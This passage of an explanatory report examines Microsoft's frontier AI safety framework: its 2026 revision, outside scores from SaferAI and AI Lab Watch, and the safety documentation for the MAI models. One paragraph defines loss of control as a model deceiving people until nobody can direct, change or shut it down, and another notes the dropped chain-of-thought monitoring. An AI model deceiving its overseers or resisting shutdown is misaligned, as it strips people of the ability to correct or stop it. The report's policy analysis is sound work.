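A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although only the state's Attorney General can sue. That is a small sum for Microsoft, but the Seoul commitments carried no penalty. However, the company still writes its own framework, so the risk of a penalty gives it a reason to promise less.

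### The 2026 revision

Microsoft revised the framework in February 2026 and said that it did so in response to the California law, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These are the main changes:

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | Three, all with thresholds | Adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, without thresholds | Tighter in principle |
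| Models to screen | Microsoft's own triggers, including 10^26 FLOPs of pre-training | Models that EU, California or New York law covers | Mixed |
| Fine-tuned models | No separate rule | Screened if the fine-tuning was substantial, even if another company made the original | Tighter |
| Timing of the screen | During and after pre-training, before release, then every six months | The same, plus a screen after post-training | Slightly tighter |
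| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | Only after material changes to the model's risk profile | Looser |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Looser |
| Publishing changes | At the time of adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days, if material | Tighter |

Loss of control means a model can undermine human control, for example through deception, until nobody can reliably direct, change or shut it down. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs at scale. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for both and how much risk to accept. Until it sets risk levels for them, the rule that every rating must be low or medium cannot apply to either.

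Microsoft now also describes how it models risk. For each tracked capability, it works out who might misuse a model, in what scenario, and which technical bottlenecks they would have to get past. It uses those bottlenecks in the screen to rule out some scenarios early.

The new text on outside evaluation is a modest improvement. Experts independent of the development team decide whether to involve outsiders, and Microsoft will disclose the outsiders' role "where applicable". But an outside evaluation can consist of reviewing tests that Microsoft ran itself.

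Microsoft can defend dropping the six-monthly repeat of the deeper assessment, since it still screens models every six months and repeating the same tests on an unchanged model may not find much. But people keep discovering better ways to use old models. If customers built software that let the coding model from the example work for weeks, the 2025 framework would have required Microsoft to repeat the deeper assessment within six months. Now Microsoft would first have to decide that the model's risk profile had materially changed.

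Microsoft also removed a sentence about automatically monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. It did not mention this removal specifically in the change log.

Whether the new scope is stricter depends on the model. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOPs, the same as Microsoft's old one, but it counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as well as pre-training. New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025, also uses 10^26. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOPs. The new scope covers a model that falls under any one of these laws, so for models that Microsoft sells in Europe, the compute threshold is now about a tenth of what it was.

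The revised framework is looser for smaller models. In 2025, the framework required Microsoft to screen any model its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, however little computing power they used. The revision drops that requirement, so Microsoft might not have to screen the four-day coding model at all if it trained the model on less than 10^25 FLOPs. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, but Microsoft no longer promises to act on its own expectations of what a model can do.

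Microsoft also stopped defining "frontier capabilities", although a model must still show them to get the deeper assessment. The old definition was demanding, so removing it could lead to more or fewer deeper assessments, depending on how Microsoft now interprets the term.

The largest model that Microsoft AI, the company's model-building division, described in June 2026 is close to the EU's compute threshold. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives 34.7 billion active parameters (the weights used at each step) and 33.55 trillion training tokens (pieces of text) before reinforcement learning. At six operations per active parameter per token, a common rule of thumb, that comes to about 7 × 10^24 FLOPs. Reinforcement learning could have added the further 3 × 10^24 needed to reach the EU threshold. California's threshold is about fourteen times the estimate, so the main duties in its law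 do not yet apply to Microsoft unless the company has trained or started to train a much larger model.

In the same report, Microsoft AI put structured tests of dangerous capabilities "out of scope for this release". This may be consistent with both versions of the framework. The 2025 triggers would probably have led to a screen, since the model competed with some of Anthropic's best models. But Microsoft AI conceded that the model "does not lead the field", so it might well not have gone beyond that screen.

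The new rule on fine-tuning extends the framework to some models first developed by other companies. Microsoft will screen a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Fine-tuning usually takes much less than that, so the rule will probably apply to few models. When Microsoft does not know how much computing power another company used, it assumes 10^25 FLOPs, which sets the threshold at about 3.3 × 10^24. This is stricter than the normal rule for a very large original model, since the normal threshold for one trained with 10^26 FLOPs would be ten times as high.

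Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a small fine-tuned model, released in July 2026, that finds and patches software flaws. Microsoft's AI Red Team tested whether it could write malware and develop complete exploits, and an independent assessor reported no findings of critical severity. Neither this card nor Microsoft's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* rates its model's cyber risk as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft may have had no ratings to publish, because only models that reach the deeper assessment get one. An outsider cannot tell from the cards alone whether Microsoft screened these models and cleared them or decided that they were out of scope.

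## Outside assessments of the framework and its use

Microsoft published its framework by the Seoul deadline, but some other signatories missed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI, reports that six companies, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, had still published nothing. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, launched its Seoul Commitment Tracker in February 2025 to follow which companies kept their promises. Outsiders disagree more about how strong Microsoft's framework is than about whether it was published on time, and they have barely begun to check whether Microsoft follows it.

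### SaferAI's marks

SaferAI's December 2025 study is the most detailed assessment of the framework. The researchers marked twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that does not mention a criterion gets 0%, and one that meets it to the highest possible standard gets 100%. Firm commitments ("we will") earn higher marks than tentative ones ("we may"). The researchers wrote out their reasons for all 780 marks, so anyone can check them.

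Microsoft scored 18% overall, level with Amazon and equal to the median. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The total is the average of four groups of criteria:

| Group | What it covers | Microsoft | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Which dangers the company looks for, and how each could lead to harm | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
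| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and which test results would show too much | 13% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and repeated testing | 28% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 25% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |

Microsoft was third of the twelve on treating risks and joint last on identifying them. A few individual marks explain the gap.

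Microsoft scored 0% on publishing risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI system could contribute to a disaster. xAI, for example, listed five steps someone might take to make a biological or chemical weapon with AI. Microsoft wrote only that it maps, measures and mitigates risks. Without a list of steps, readers cannot tell which steps Microsoft's tests cover, or why a model becomes "high" risk at one level of ability and not another.

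Microsoft did much better on security, scoring 75% for defining how it would protect model weights. It had listed measures such as encryption and restricted access, and tied them to the high and critical risk levels. It scored 25% for safeguards against misuse. It had listed some of those too, including refusal training and abuse monitoring, but had not specified which ones each danger or risk level would require. The distinction seems fair, because a customer could work out from the framework roughly how Microsoft would protect a high-risk model from theft, but not how it would stop a paying user from misusing it.

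SaferAI gave Microsoft 50% for internal audit, the highest mark of any company. The score rests on a single sentence, which makes the framework subject to "broader corporate governance procedures, including independent internal audit". SaferAI could not tell whether the auditors would judge if the safeguards work or only if staff had followed the procedure. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero, so Microsoft's lead mostly reflects how poorly the others did.

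Some of the marks are hard to defend. The researchers acknowledged Microsoft's "clear commitment" to pause if it cannot control a risk, but gave it 25% because the trigger was vague. xAI got 50% for writing that it "may" temporarily shut a system down, which the researchers called heavily hedged. Perhaps xAI gained because the criterion also covers withdrawing a model after release, but its higher mark still seems inconsistent with the rule that firm promises earn more.

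Microsoft also got some marks that look generous. SaferAI gave it 75% for sharing test results, partly because Microsoft seemed to promise detailed results to members of the Frontier Model Forum. The quoted passages do not support that reading. Microsoft promised to contribute to research through the Forum and, separately, to give detailed documentation to users of its models.

None of this changes the total much, because each criterion carries little weight. If SaferAI had doubled the mark for pausing, Microsoft's overall score would have risen by less than one point. The exact 18% depends on many small judgements, but SaferAI would have to have made a lot of errors in the same direction for Microsoft's true score to be near Anthropic's.

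### Is the standard fair?

SaferAI calls its criteria an "aspirational benchmark". It argues that regulators and investors may expect AI companies to give the same kind of assurance as other dangerous industries, so it is worth measuring how far the companies fall short. An obvious objection is that those industries had decades of accidents to learn from. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from past failures, but there is no comparable record of AI models helping people start pandemics.

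In SaferAI's ratings, all twelve companies got 0% for stating the risk they would accept as a severity multiplied by a probability, so it would be unreasonable to hold that against Microsoft in particular. Microsoft has less excuse where another company has already done what SaferAI asks. For example, G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, got 90% for setting up a management committee on AI risk, while Microsoft got 0%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times Microsoft's total.

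Even that comparison needs some caution. SaferAI points out that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to keep them. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third.

Another dispute is about relative risk. SaferAI marked Microsoft down for considering how much a model adds to the tools people already have, because that makes its standard depend on how much risk other companies accept. The Frontier Model Forum has argued, by contrast, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies when rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both points are valid but incomplete. Microsoft would have a better answer to SaferAI if it also named a level of danger it would not accept, whatever its rivals had released.

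The researchers acknowledge a bigger limitation, which is that they scored only the frameworks and not model cards (the short documents that companies publish about individual models), research papers or companies' internal practices. A company would score badly if it had good safeguards but a thin document, and well if it had an impressive document but ignored it. The researchers also checked only whether a company had described a threshold, not whether the threshold was in the right place.

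### What the 2026 revision would change

SaferAI graded the February 2025 version of Microsoft's framework, so its grades do not describe the version now in force. SaferAI revised its paper in 2026 but still quotes the older text, under which Microsoft tracks three capabilities and repeats the deeper assessment every six months.

Microsoft has since filled several of the gaps on paper. Its new text covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, which SaferAI had criticised the earlier version for omitting. SaferAI had also found no process for discovering unfamiliar risks. Microsoft now lists several, including incident monitoring and open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has yet identified. It also says it builds risk models with advice from outside experts, but the framework does not include the models.

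Microsoft also scored 0% on what it would do after something went wrong. In the revised framework, it commits to investigating serious incidents, reporting them to regulators and affected customers "as appropriate", and reviewing its own practices afterwards.

However, Microsoft's score for how often it tests would probably fall. SaferAI had given it 75%, citing the repetition of both assessments every six months, but Microsoft has since dropped the fixed schedule for the deeper assessment.

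The improvements would raise Microsoft's total score only modestly. Google DeepMind got 75% for its coverage of known risks, with a list much like Microsoft's new one. If Microsoft now got the same mark instead of 25%, its total would rise by 2.5 points. The other improvements might add a few more points, putting Microsoft in the low twenties, still well behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

The revision came two months after SaferAI's study, but the timing does not show that the study caused it. Microsoft attributed its changes to new laws and the EU's code of practice. SaferAI notes that its own criteria resemble parts of that code, so a company trying to satisfy the code would address some of SaferAI's criticisms even if it had not read the study.

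### Why other verdicts differ

On his website AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025) scored seven companies on what they were doing to prevent an AI catastrophe. In July 2025 Microsoft received 0% for sharing information about risks, for preparing to stop catastrophic misuse, and for preparing to protect its models from the world's most capable hackers. It received 1% for planning, which meant preparing for the possibility that dangerous abilities arrive soon and are hard to make safe.

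Microsoft's 0% on protection from the most capable hackers hardly sets it apart, since no company scored above 5%. Its zero on sharing information stands out more, because Anthropic had 35% and OpenAI 32%. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so the scores do not reflect Microsoft's 2026 testing agreements with the American and British governments or its revised framework.

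Meta also got 0% for sharing information on AI Lab Watch, although both it and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so membership alone evidently earned no points. Wang and colleagues, who gave Microsoft 73.3% on the White House commitments, had awarded it two points for the same membership.

*Common elements of frontier AI safety policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the frameworks but does not score them. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. The Summer 2025 edition used 33 indicators, covering much more than the frameworks. But neither that edition nor the Summer 2026 edition grades Microsoft.

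| Assessment | What it measures | Result for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether public documents show that a company did what the White House commitments asked | 73.3% |
| SaferAI | How much the framework's text promises, against the standards of other dangerous industries | 18% |
| AI Lab Watch | What a company is doing about catastrophic risks | 0% or 1% in four categories |
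| METR | What the frameworks have in common | No score |
| Future of Life Institute | A company's safety practices in general | Not graded |

These researchers' percentages for Microsoft differ widely mostly because they measured different things. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for meeting a fairly basic requirement, such as having a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws. SaferAI gave partial credit against a standard that no company comes close to meeting. Stein-Perlman wanted preparation for disasters that have not happened yet, and Microsoft could keep all its promises to the White House without doing much of that.

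Other companies' results vary in the same way. Meta got 21% from SaferAI but 5% overall on AI Lab Watch, because it had written a fairly detailed framework but did worse on other measures. Microsoft's low scores are consistent with one another and with its respectable result on the White House commitments.

### The MAI models

None of these assessments shows what Microsoft did with the models it released in 2026. SaferAI did not consider model cards, and AI Lab Watch had already stopped its assessments. The cards and reports for those models are therefore the best public evidence of whether Microsoft uses its framework.

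SaferAI gave Microsoft 75% for promising to publish a model's evaluations and risk classification, which tied for the highest score among the companies it rated. A high score doesn't guarantee that a company will keep the promise. xAI also scored 75%, but it had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite having committed to share its test results.

Microsoft AI launched its main reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, in June 2026, along with six others for tasks such as coding, voice and images. Microsoft's model card for MAI-Thinking-1 contains no test results or risk rating. Its "Safety techniques" section cites "Humanist Superintelligence principles", meaning that AI should serve people and not replace them, and refers readers to a technical paper for the safety evaluations, but it names no technique. Microsoft is the model's provider, but the card's entry for an acceptable use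 policy reads "The provider has not supplied this information".

In the technical paper, Microsoft AI put structured tests of dangerous capabilities out of scope. So Microsoft published safety evaluations for its flagship model, but not the kind the framework bases its risk levels on.

This is a breach only if the model should have had the deeper assessment, and the evidence on that is mixed. The framework's first screen covers six areas, including advanced software engineering. In its launch announcement, *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Microsoft AI told customers that MAI-Thinking-1 "matches leading models on key software engineering benchmarks". But IntuitionLabs' *Microsoft MAI Models Explained* reports that the model scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, behind Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

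Matching the leaders would not have triggered the deeper assessment under the 2025 definition of frontier capabilities. Microsoft had dropped that definition by the time of the launch, so it has to decide for itself whether matching them is enough. It may reasonably have decided that this model did not qualify for the deeper assessment, but it has not explained why on the card, where a customer would look.

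According to the card, Microsoft also limited the model to a private preview, and customers had to request access. This is consistent with the framework, which lists phased release to trusted users as a possible safeguard, but companies often launch products this way for commercial reasons.

The documentation for earlier models is thinner. Microsoft named MAI-Vision-1 as one of its in-house models in October 2025 but had published no separate card for it by July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*. A card for MAI-1-preview, a language model from 2025, is also not easy to find, which is weak evidence that none exists. Neither gap shows that Microsoft broke a promise, because the framework applies to its most capable models and a specialised vision model is unlikely to be one of them.

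Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, its flaw-finding model, without a cyber risk rating. Microsoft says the model has only 5 billion active parameters. By the same rule of thumb as for MAI-Thinking-1, it would have needed about 330 trillion tokens of training to reach the EU's compute threshold, roughly ten times what MAI-Thinking-1 had before reinforcement learning.

The model almost certainly falls below the compute thresholds in the laws that now decide what Microsoft must screen. Because it is a fine-tuned version of another small model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, Microsoft would also have to screen it if the fine-tuning took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. There is still a strong reason to want a rating, because the skill of finding flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders, and a specialised model can be good at it without being large. Microsoft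 could clear up most of the doubt by adding a line to each model card stating whether the framework applied to the model and how much of the process it went through.
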